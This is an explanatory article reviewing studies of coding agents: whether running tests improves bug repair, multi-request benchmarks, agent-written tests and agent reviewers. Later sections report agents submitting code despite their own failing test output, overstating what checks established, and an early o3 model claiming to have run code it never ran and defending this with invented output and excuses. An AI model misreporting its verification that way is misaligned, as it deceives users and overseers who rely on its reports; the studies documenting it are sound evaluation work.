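At the strictest level, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the project's required libraries. The agent could still search and read files, and use Python for small calculations. The two quota levels gave it a budget of one or three points. A test run used one point and a script used 0.3. At the next level, the agent could run anything, but the prompt told it to keep the cost in mind. The last level had no restrictions. The table gives the resolve rate in percent.

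| Agent and tasks | Prohibited | One point | Three points | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Unrestricted access raised the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points for the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. OpenCode, an open-source agent, used the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and gained nothing on average.

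Every agent attempted the same tasks at each level of access, so the researchers could see which outcomes changed. On the Verified tasks, Claude Code solved nine only when it could run tests and six only when it could not. If access made no difference, each of these 15 tasks would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 61% of the time. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant.

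When the prompt prohibited running tests, Claude Code still tried to run them about 0.8 times per task. Roughly half of those attempts gave it a usable pass or failure, compared with about five usable results per task when it had full access. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified tasks with a harness that blocked test commands. Claude Code then solved 63%, compared with 67% with full access. The gap is slightly larger than under the prompt-based ban, but is still only four tasks.

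The quotas worked much less well. With a budget of one point, Claude Code launched more than six test runs per task. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included the line "Unused budget is wasted opportunity!" The middle columns of the table therefore compare different instructions more than different amounts of access.

OpenCode got its best results with the one-point budget. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlimited test output filled the model's small context window, so it often finished without changing any code. On the Lite tasks, OpenCode produced a patch for 74 of 100 tasks with the one-point budget and for only 50 with full access. But it launched more test runs per task with the budget (12.9) than without it (10.7), which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

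Without test runs, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on the Lite tasks and 62% fewer on the Verified tasks, and a typical Lite attempt took about 9 minutes instead of 17. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and less than 1% fewer on Verified, because it used several hundred thousand tokens per task even without running tests. Forgoing test runs also avoids the work of setting up a working environment for every project, which these figures leave out.

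### Why access changed so little

An agent can run code to find a bug or to check a repair. The commercial agents rarely needed to run code to find the bug. On tasks they solved both with and without test runs, they edited at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time in either case. Claude Code ran something before its first edit in 55% of these tasks, but only about half of those runs pointed to the bug, for example with a file path or line number. Many of the other runs stopped because of a problem with the environment.

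*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how such problems lead agents to run the same tests repeatedly. Django, a widely used web framework, runs its tests with its own script. One agent had to look through the project's test folder to find that script before it could run 31 tests. Other agents cut the output short and had to rerun the tests to see the rest, and some kept repeating tests whose results were already clear.

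The commercial agents also usually left their first patch unchanged. Between 54% and 66% of their attempts involved a single edit, depending on the agent and the level of access. In those attempts, any later test run either passed or did not lead to a correction.

Many of these unrevised patches were correct, but the agents' own checks also missed many incorrect ones. Among failed tasks on which the agent ran a check after its first edit, at least one check passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. OpenCode ran such a check on only about half of its failed tasks, and at least one check passed in 11% of those.

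The figures for the commercial agents count a single pass at any point after the first edit, so the agent may have passed an old test unrelated to the bug, or passed with a version of the patch that it later changed. The paper's tables also give inconsistent counts of the tasks Claude Code failed, 58 in one place and 84 in another. Even so, passing checks were common among the failures, and a check that passes for good and bad patches alike gives the agent little evidence that its patch is correct.

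### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that 70% of an agent's patches are correct, and that a correct patch passes the agent's own test 95% of the time. Let w be the share of wrong patches that also pass. The chance that a passing patch is correct is then:

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × w)

All the numbers here are invented. The table compares a weak test with a strong one on 1,000 patches, 700 of which are correct.

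| | Weak test (w = 80%) | Strong test (w = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong patches that pass | 240 | 60 |
| Chance that a passing patch is correct | 73% | 92% |
| Correct patches that fail | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong patches that fail | 60 | 240 |

A pass on the weak test raises the agent's confidence from 70% to only about 73%, while a pass on the strong test justifies about 92%.

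How much the code can improve depends on which patches fail the test. Suppose the agent revises every patch that fails, and of those it repairs half of the wrong ones and breaks a fifth of the correct ones. With the weak test, it repairs 30 patches and breaks 7, which raises the share of correct patches from 70% to 72.3%. With the strong test, it repairs 120 and breaks 7, which raises the share to 81.3%. An experiment with 100 tasks would probably not detect the improvement from the weak test.

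The 81% and 100% from the failed tasks can't simply replace w. When a test catches a wrong patch and the agent repairs it, the task counts as a success, so the remaining failures contain a higher share of misses than wrong patches overall. But full access barely raised the resolve rate, so the tests can't have led to many repairs.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of test quality directly in *ExecCritic*. One agent wrote a test from the problem report, without seeing any attempt at a patch. A second agent then had up to five chances to revise its patch in response to the test, which it could not alter. The second agent, which used a Qwen model, solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without these tests, 57.3% with tests by the same Qwen model, and 65.3% with tests by GPT-5.6 Sol.

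The harness accepted a test only if it failed on the original faulty code. A test can fail for the wrong reason, such as expecting something nobody asked for, and it will then also fail on a good patch. Only 22.2% of the Qwen model's attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' repair. Having a separate agent write the test did not prevent the loss, since that agent can also misread the bug report.

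In one case from Django, a good test exposed a bug in the agent's first patch. The code had to reject an argument of the wrong type, but the patch checked the type only if the argument counted as true. An empty list counts as false in Python, so it got through. A test with an empty list failed, so the agent changed the condition to check everything except a missing value, and the patch then passed.

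Better reasoning about a test can also make it more useful. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes an agent that works out the inputs and expected outputs in words before it writes its tests. On part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, this step raised the resolve rate from 61% to 68% with MiniMax-M3. The agent wrote and ran tests both with and without this step, so the gain did not come from being able to run code.

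### Agents that write tests and one that rarely does

Some models solve many tasks while writing almost no tests of their own. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model used Mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the decision to the model. The table gives percentages of the 500 tasks.

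| Model | Wrote a new test file | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 solved more tasks than three models that wrote tests for nearly everything. The models differ in many other ways, and a weaker model may need its tests more, so this doesn't show that writing tests is useless. The count covers only new Python files whose names mark them as tests. It leaves out the project's existing tests and short checks typed into the shell, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 left its work unchecked. In 115 GPT-5.2 trajectories from the same harness, Lin and colleagues found that the model ran tests about twice per task.

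The files do less checking than their names suggest. A test normally contains assertions, which compare a result with an expected value and stop the program if they differ. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 5 assertions and 20 statements that print a value. The other models whose files the researchers analysed also wrote more print statements than assertions.

When a file only prints a value, the model has to judge whether the value is correct. The file exits with status zero even if the answer it prints from `days_overdue` is wrong. Lin and colleagues treated an exit status of zero as one sign of a successful run when they counted public trajectories, so some of the passes they recorded may have printed wrong answers.

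Chen, Peng and colleagues then changed the prompt. They told the two models that wrote fewer tests to create at least one test file, and told two of the others to create none.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.7% |
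| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 | −32.9% |

The totals of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, although 54 tasks switched between solved and unsolved. The new test files may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but each task had only one run per prompt, and a second run with the old prompt would also have changed some outcomes.

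Both models that were told to stop writing tests scored lower. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, and the researchers say their results do not establish equal effectiveness. Kimi K2 Thinking also ignored the instruction on about 30% of the tasks. The instruction covered only new files, so the agent could still run the project's own tests, which makes this restriction milder than the ban Lin and colleagues imposed.

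### How far the results reach

With only 100 tasks in each comparison, a real difference may not reach statistical significance. Lin and colleagues also ran equivalence tests to see whether they could rule out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction. They could do so only for Codex on the Verified tasks, where the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.8 points worse to 4.8 points better with full access.

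The results for the two commercial agents are more informative when combined. In 400 pairs of attempts, the agents solved the task only with full access in 21 pairs and only under the prohibition in 16. A rough calculation that treats the pairs as independent suggests that the effect of full access is between a loss of 2 percentage points and a gain of 4. The true range is probably a little wider because both agents attempted the same tasks. This is good evidence against a large benefit on these tasks, but the benefit could still be large enough to matter to a developer.

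The same data provide little evidence about harder bugs. On the 13 Verified tasks where the developers' repair had at least four separate parts, Claude Code solved six with execution prohibited and three with full access. The paper treats this as refuting the idea that execution helps more on complex bugs, but a difference of three tasks is far too small to refute it.

The hidden tests also have faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. On such a task, a correct patch fails whether or not the agent ran it, which makes any benefit of execution look smaller. The agent may also have been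 right in some of the failed cases where its own check passed.

Other hidden tests are too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests, which rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. In one task, Django had to supply a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number.

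The patches came from the top 30 agents in the benchmark's public ranking. Under the stronger tests, their resolve rates fell by an average of 14.56 points, and the leader dropped from first place to fifth as its rate fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Lenient scoring could also hide a benefit of running code, because an agent that tried a numeric password and corrected its patch would get the same score as one that didn't. Lin and colleagues scored their patches with the original tests, so their experiment could not detect such an improvement.

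Memorization is another possible explanation. The bugs and their repairs were public before the commercial models were trained, and OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been exposed to some of the tasks. A model that has memorized a repair has less need to run tests. To check for copying, Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote with and without the ability to run code. The patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, so word-for-word recall is unlikely to explain most of the results. The models could still have recalled the right file and the general idea of the repair, then written the code afresh.

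The researchers also point out that the training data for OpenCode's model ended before SWE-bench Verified was released. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Verified is a subset of an older benchmark and the repairs were already public. OpenCode also solved so few tasks that its results provide little evidence about stronger agents.

The tasks are also limited because each describes a real bug that needs a repair, so an agent that always edits the code is never penalized for it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) uses tasks where somebody has already fixed the bug, so the right response is to change nothing. When the researchers removed the project's history and did not set up an environment for running it, agents tried to reproduce the bug much less often before editing. Running the code could have shown them that there was nothing to fix. But even with a working environment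 and a passing test for the bug, agents made unnecessary edits in a large share of cases.

### Newer models and other tasks

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison by Lin and colleagues on private code or with models from late 2026. Newer models might choose better tests, but being able to run code does not ensure that they will. In *FeatureArc*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could run their own checks, but after a failed stage of a project they overlooked the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed.

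The closest newer experiment had a very different result from the one on bug repair. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write static-analysis checkers, programs that read source code without running it and warn about a particular kind of defect. For each of 300 tasks, the agent received a known security flaw and the developers' repair. Its checker had to report the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one, and raise few false alarms elsewhere.

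DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 39.67% of the tasks when it could see the results of running its checker, and on 13.33% when the researchers hid them. Without the results, the share of checkers that could be built fell from 92.67% to 67.33%, and the share that distinguished the two versions fell from 90.67% to 41.67%. The agent made about 72 tool calls per task in both conditions, so it had not given up sooner.

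He and colleagues warn that the run with feedback came from an earlier set of experiments under different conditions, so the missing feedback may not account for the whole gap. The gap is still more than 20 times the average for the commercial agents on bug repair, plausibly because the tasks differ. A checker has to work inside a specialised analysis program, whose behaviour a model may find hard to predict from reading. The agent also starts with two versions of the code and knows what its checker should do on each. A checker fails at once if it misses the flaw or reports it in both versions, so running it on both is a much stronger test than most tests that agents write for their own repairs.

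## Experiments in which agents build on unchecked work

Most experiments with coding agents end after one task, but users usually ask for something else next. In the invoice example, the manager might ask for `days_overdue`, then the program that emails late payers, then a monthly summary, and run none of them until the end. Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench to measure what happens when nobody checks the work between tasks.

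The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers one or more consecutive changes that the developers made and wrote tests for. The developers changed 73 lines in the median request. The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with a written specification and the project as it stood after the previous request. It can edit files and run code and tests, and it submits when it considers the work finished.

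The researchers then run the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. If the new request's tests fail, the submission is a silent miss. If a test that used to pass now fails, the agent has caused a regression. The agent never learns the result and gets the next request either way.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The first two columns give the percentage of chains, and the last gives the percentage of requests on the first attempt.

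| Model | All tests pass after request 20 | No failure at any point | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 75.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 73.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 73.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 | 73.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3 | 37.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2 | 33.3 | 71.8 |
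| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 66.2 |
| Average | 51.4 | 39.6 | 74.1 |

### Why one request has two success rates

The paper's abstract contrasts the 51% for whole chains with 95% for single requests. The last column of the table also covers single requests, but its figures range from 66% to 84%.

The 95% figure appears to describe requests that start from the developers' own code. The closest results in the paper come from such runs, where the ten models completed 93.2% to 96.5% of requests. The code each request builds on is correct in these runs, so an agent can fail only through its own work on that request.

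The 66% to 84% range describes requests inside the chains, where mistakes carry over. A request counts as complete only if the agent has also repaired any tests from earlier requests that were failing when it started that request. If an agent gets request 3 wrong and never fixes it, requests 4 to 20 all count as incomplete, even if the agent handles them perfectly.

Of 55,545 requests graded on first attempts, 73.0% ended with every test passing. Another 18.3% left an old failure in place but added no new one, and 8.6% added a new failure. The agents therefore added no new failure in about 91% of requests, which is much closer to 95% than 73.0% is. Most of the apparent drop from 95% comes from counting the same mistake at several requests.

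The 95% figure is also slightly inflated, because those runs used only points in a chain that the same model had also reached with its own correct code. Depending on the model, this excluded 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, including some of the harder ones. At 12% to 20% of the remaining points, the next request's tests passed before the agent did anything.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose an agent fails 4% of its requests, and each failure is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through 20 requests without one is:

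0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

This calculation approximates the stricter measure in the table, which requires that nothing fails at any point. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta calculated how often a chain with no failures so far had its first failure at a given request. The rate was about 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, and it did not decrease as the chains went on. At these rates, 56.8% and 28.7% of chains would have no failures over 20 requests. The actual figures on first attempts were 55.7% and 27.5%.

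The other measure depends only on the state of the project after request 20, so an agent can break something at request 5, repair it at request 7, and still complete the chain. The ten models made 2,800 first attempts. In 1,079 of them nothing ever failed, and in another 360 something failed but every test passed at the end. A few of the 1,079 failed the final check because of tests that had never worked in the grading environment. That leaves 1,417 completed chains, or 50.6%. Only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point passed again later, usually within one or two requests.

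An agent with a 95% chance of passing each request would get through only 36% of chains without a failure, even if its mistakes did no harm to later work. The headline fall from 95% to 51% is therefore not evidence that building on broken code makes agents worse.

The requests also differ greatly in difficulty, so 4% is an average over easy and hard ones. There were 46 chains that all ten models completed on the first attempt and 44 that none of them did. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would fall into either group.

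### Who wrote the code, and whether it was correct

Agents might do badly late in a chain because code written by agents is harder to extend, even when it works. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta prepared two versions of a project at the same point in its history. One contained the developers' code, and the other contained code the model had written, retrying each request until its hidden tests passed. The model then attempted the next request eight times from each version.

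Across eleven models, results on the agent's code were slightly worse on average, by 1 percentage point, and ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. The comparison includes only projects for which a model produced correct code, so it provides little evidence about the code that agents write on the projects they find hardest.

The researchers then looked at requests that came right after a silent miss. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake could not count twice. Five models failed between 21.8% and 30.4% of these requests, an average of 18 percentage points more than after a correct submission.

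Some of that increase occurs because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder, whether or not the existing code is broken. Cuadron and Gupta therefore also gave three models the same requests on the developers' correct code. The table gives the percentage that failed.

| Model | On the developers' code | After the model's own miss | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
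| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1 | 21.8 | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5 | 28.5 | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6 | 25.0 | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

This experiment is the best evidence that unnoticed mistakes damage later work. The paper's summary is that requests fail about twice as often on a broken project. That is accurate for GPT-6 Astra, but Kimi K3's failure rate more than quadrupled, and the interval for Claude Fable 5's difference includes zero. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also each ran with different reasoning settings in the two conditions, which could account for part of their differences.

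Mistakes also seem to accumulate. The five models failed 13% to 22% of the time when a request built on one unrepaired mistake, and 67% to 93% when it built on five or more. Cuadron and Gupta treat this pattern as descriptive rather than causal, because a chain with five mistakes is usually a hard one.

### How agents break their own earlier work

In 44% of the first attempts that failed somewhere, the first failure included a regression. Of these regressions, 85% broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, which means the agent had undone its own work.

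One case comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, labels placed above a function, that would turn the function into a command. Two of them, `@app.argument` and `@app.option`, had to do this even when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly. Request 9 asked that the three also work together on one function.

The agent checked the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It saw that the latest commit had added the decorators and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". The agent had made that commit itself for request 8, but it was now in a new conversation and had no record of the earlier specification. It rewrote the decorators so that one used alone no longer registered a command. All 41 application tests that it could see passed, and so did the hidden test for request 9. Two hidden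 tests for request 8 failed and kept failing until the end of the chain.

The agent's reading was understandable, because the specification for request 9 left out decorators used alone and stated that the command decorator completes the registration. Across all models, only 12 of 24 graded attempts at this request passed. A visible test from request 8 would have shown whether the reading was correct. When Cuadron and Gupta let agents see the tests of earlier requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the later requests.

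### What the agents' own tests add

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was very weak evidence that the code was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the remaining submissions must have failed about 9% of the time. The agents' checks were even less informative than the weak test in the Bayes example.

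Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agents basing their tests on the code they had written rather than the request they had received. In another experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, before seeing any code. Depending on the model, 30% to 56% of these test suites accepted the developers' correct implementation. Failing such a test is therefore also weak evidence that the code is wrong.

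Agents sometimes submitted their work despite having evidence that it failed. In at least 43 of 300 sampled silent misses from five models, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. Some projects have tests that fail for unrelated reasons, which gives an agent an excuse to ignore a failing test.

### The same wrong patch several times

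A user without hidden tests might run an agent several times and trust a patch that it produces repeatedly. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested how far such repetition can be trusted, using 1,750 trajectories on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four models attempted each task five times with an ordinary prompt, which produced 1,000 of the trajectories. The other 750 came from runs with extra instructions.

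| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs with a correct patch | Tasks with five submissions, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so anyone checking only whether runs finished would have seen no failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted patches less often but was right more often. When it submitted no patch, the user could at least tell that something had gone wrong, although in some of those runs the agent had repeated the same search commands until it ran out of steps.

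When a model failed all five times, its patches usually resembled one another. In one task, the library Astropy silently converted one kind of table column, and the developers fixed this by removing the conversion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead kept the conversion and added a warning, and none of its five patches passed. Mehta interprets the resemblance as a sign that the model misreads the problem the same way each time. The comparison only partly supports this, because its baseline is patches for different tasks, which would look less alike than any two patches for the same bug. A faulty hidden test could also reject the same good patch five times, and OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests in this benchmark.

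Telling the agent to think or test first made almost no difference. When GPT-5 had to explain the bug before editing, its success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. When it had to write a failing test first, the rate was 44.0%, and the number of tasks with five wrong submissions fell from 19 to 16.

Mehta also gave the agents ten tasks in which the bug was already fixed, a method like that of *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. Each model had 50 runs, and the share in which it submitted an edit anyway ranged from 60% to 90% across models. GPT-5 submitted an empty patch most often, in 40% of its runs. Mehta counts any edit as a failure, even a harmless one, so the test measures how readily agents edit code more than how much they damage it.

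### Reading too much into a passing check

An agent can also run a good test, see it pass, and draw the wrong conclusion. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) traced how individual checks ended up passing in repairs by two small open models, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Devstral Small 2.

One repair concerned how Django handles the text that a command prints. Programs often hold such text back briefly, and calling `flush()` should send it out at once, but in this version of Django the call had no effect. The developers' test writes a message, calls `flush()`, writes another message, and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point.

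Qwen's patch flushed the output after every write but left `flush()` broken. The test passed because the two writes had already flushed the output, and the agent declared the bug fixed. The patch failed when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to `flush()`. It also caused an error with outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. Devstral's patch repaired `flush()` and passed all of these checks. Both patches passed the original test, which checked only that something had flushed the output.

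In another Django task, Qwen corrected the order of records sorted by a key. The patch passed both required test suites, and the agent finished. But the patch also deleted a line that handled sorting by a related record, so items that should have been sorted by rating were sorted by their keys instead. The agent's conclusion went beyond what it had tested. One of Django's existing tests would have exposed the mistake, but it was not among the checks for the task.

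Gao also gave models records of finished checks, some with pieces missing, and asked what the checks established. All 122 verdicts the models gave were correct, but the evidence didn't always support the accounts that came with them. Of the 128 responses, 16 misreported facts from the records, and another 11 reported the facts correctly but claimed more than the checks covered.

Gao selected these cases because they could be analyzed in detail, and does not estimate how common they are. Both models are also much weaker than those in BOBA-Bench.

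### Agents as reviewers

A second agent could review each submission before the next request builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same author. The reviewers did not know who the author was, and they could write and run tests.

The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. That average combines two opposite habits, which four of them show.

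| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the code it reviewed. GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the wrong code, but it rejected correct code just as often, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, approved the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 18.8% of pairs.

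In ordinary use, even that reviewer would raise mostly false alarms, because most submissions are correct. Suppose 90 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, roughly the rate in the chains. If Claude Opus 5.5 performed as it did in the experiment, it would reject about 21 of the wrong submissions and 71 of the correct ones, so fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be right. It would accept the other 69 wrong submissions.

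Each author had already submitted the wrong code as finished, often after its own tests had passed, so the easy mistakes were gone and the reviewer's task was hard. The 53% result applies to using a reviewer to catch what the author missed, and is not an estimate of how well models review code in general.

Some models accept more wrong code when they review their own work. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those written by other models. A model that misread the request when writing the code may well misread it again when reviewing it.

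### One message from outside

A person who runs a program can often tell that it is wrong without knowing why. To imitate this, Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains and, whenever the code failed hidden tests for the requests so far, gave the agent one chance to repair it before the next request. The agent received the last specification again in a fresh conversation, with a message that external verification had failed but no explanation. It got no chance to repair the code after request 20.

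The message raised the average share of completed chains from 50.6% to 59.4%. The effect ranged from 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22.1 for GLM-5.3, and the 95% interval included zero for three of the ten models.

The repairs also broke some passing tests. The share of chains in which a passing test later broke rose from 35.4% to 40.8% on average, with increases of 3.2 to 8.9 points across models. An agent in a repair round no longer has the conversation in which it wrote the code, so it has to work out again what the code is for. The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

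A successful repair seemed to remove the harm to later work. In runs with five models, 3% to 12% of requests failed after a repaired mistake, compared with 23% to 31% after a mistake the agent had tried and failed to repair. Mistakes that are easy to repair may also be less harmful, so the repair may not explain the whole difference.

More information helped more than more attempts. The table gives the percentage of mistakes that two models repaired.

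| Model | One bare message | Up to four bare messages | One message naming the failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6 | 14.4 | 37.1 |

An agent that gets a bare message, without test names, can tell that it is wrong about the code but has to guess what it is wrong about. A test's name usually indicates the behaviour in question. Agents given the names also changed more code, and they broke a passing test in about 12% of rounds, compared with 5% to 7% of rounds with the bare message.

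The messages came from the hidden tests, so they were always correct, whereas a user may complain about code that works. The researchers randomly rejected some correct submissions in runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that kept one conversation open throughout. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of having a verdict.

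### Specifications, harnesses and memory

Language models wrote the specifications in BOBA-Bench from the developers' tests, so some failures may come from requirements that the tests check but the specifications omit. Models from three companies had to accept each specification, and two of those models rewrote about a quarter of the specifications during this process. No person has yet reviewed a sample of them.

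In the paper's own analysis, a model examined all 4,787 requests at which a new failure appeared, and a second model reran the 1,733 doubtful cases. The second model concluded that in 795 of them, 17% of all the failures, a hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Leaving these out would lower the rate of new failures from 8.6% to about 7.2%. However, for 96% of the failed requests, at least one model or attempt had passed from a correct starting point, so few were impossible.

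Hiding the developers' tests also leaves outdated tests in the project. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 noticed two failing tests and changed the code until they passed. The developers had since rewritten both tests to expect the opposite, but the agent could not see the new versions. Its change broke requests 2 and 3. This problem would not arise on a team that keeps its tests up to date.

All the main results come from one harness, Mini-SWE-agent. Cuadron and Gupta tried four of the models with three other harnesses on 58 chains, and none of these harnesses raised the number of completed chains. GLM-5.3-Flash completed only 15 chains in Codex, compared with 32 in Mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the low scores, though 58 chains are too few to rule out a modest improvement with another harness.

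Every harness in that comparison began each request with an empty conversation. In earlier runs of the benchmark, which kept a single conversation through the whole chain, the agents got every request right in a much larger share of chains. Claude Fable 5 did so in 65.7% of chains, compared with 36.4% of its first attempts with fresh conversations. The figures were 52.1% and 36.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and 48.2% and 32.9% for Kimi K3.

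Cuadron and Gupta did not design these runs as a comparison, and other settings may have differed. But the gaps are large, and they fit the cleo case, where the agent undid a feature because it no longer had the request that explained it. Losing the conversation right after a mistake mattered much less. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did about as well on the next request with or without the conversation, and Claude Fable 5 failed 4 percentage points more often without it. An agent that keeps its earlier requests, or leaves tests for them in the project, might complete noticeably more than 51% of such chains without being told whether its work was correct.

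## Tests of whether agents report checks they did not make

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before almost every submission, so their reports were usually based on actual test runs. A message such as "all tests pass" can also be false because the agent ran no tests. Hidden tests cannot detect this, so researchers compare the agent's message with its trajectory.

### A model with no code tool

If a model has no tool for executing code, every claim it makes to have run code is false. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without such a tool. o3 is a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

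Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations with o3 and searched them for recurring behaviour using Docent, its software for analysing transcripts. People wrote some of the conversations by hand. An investigator agent, another language model instructed to look for false claims, generated many more by sending o3 a request and asking follow-up questions.

In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed that it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. It also defended such claims when users questioned them. When one user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a number that was not prime. Challenged on this, it said it had checked the number with a Python library and showed the program's supposed output. After conceding that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error and said that the real prime was lost because it had already closed the interpreter,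 although there had been no interpreter.

The 71 transcripts do not give a rate for ordinary use, because the investigator agent was trying to provoke false claims.

Transluce offered several hypotheses. Training that rewards only the final answer may encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about scoring. Pretending to run code may also be useful, since a model can sometimes reason more accurately by writing out what a program would print. If o3 had a code tool during training, it may have continued to act as though it still had one.

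Another possible explanation for o3's answers to follow-up questions is that OpenAI's o-series models lose their private reasoning after each turn. When a user asks how o3 found a number, the conversation still contains the number and the model's claim that it ran code, but not the reasoning that produced them. The model has to construct an explanation from what remains.

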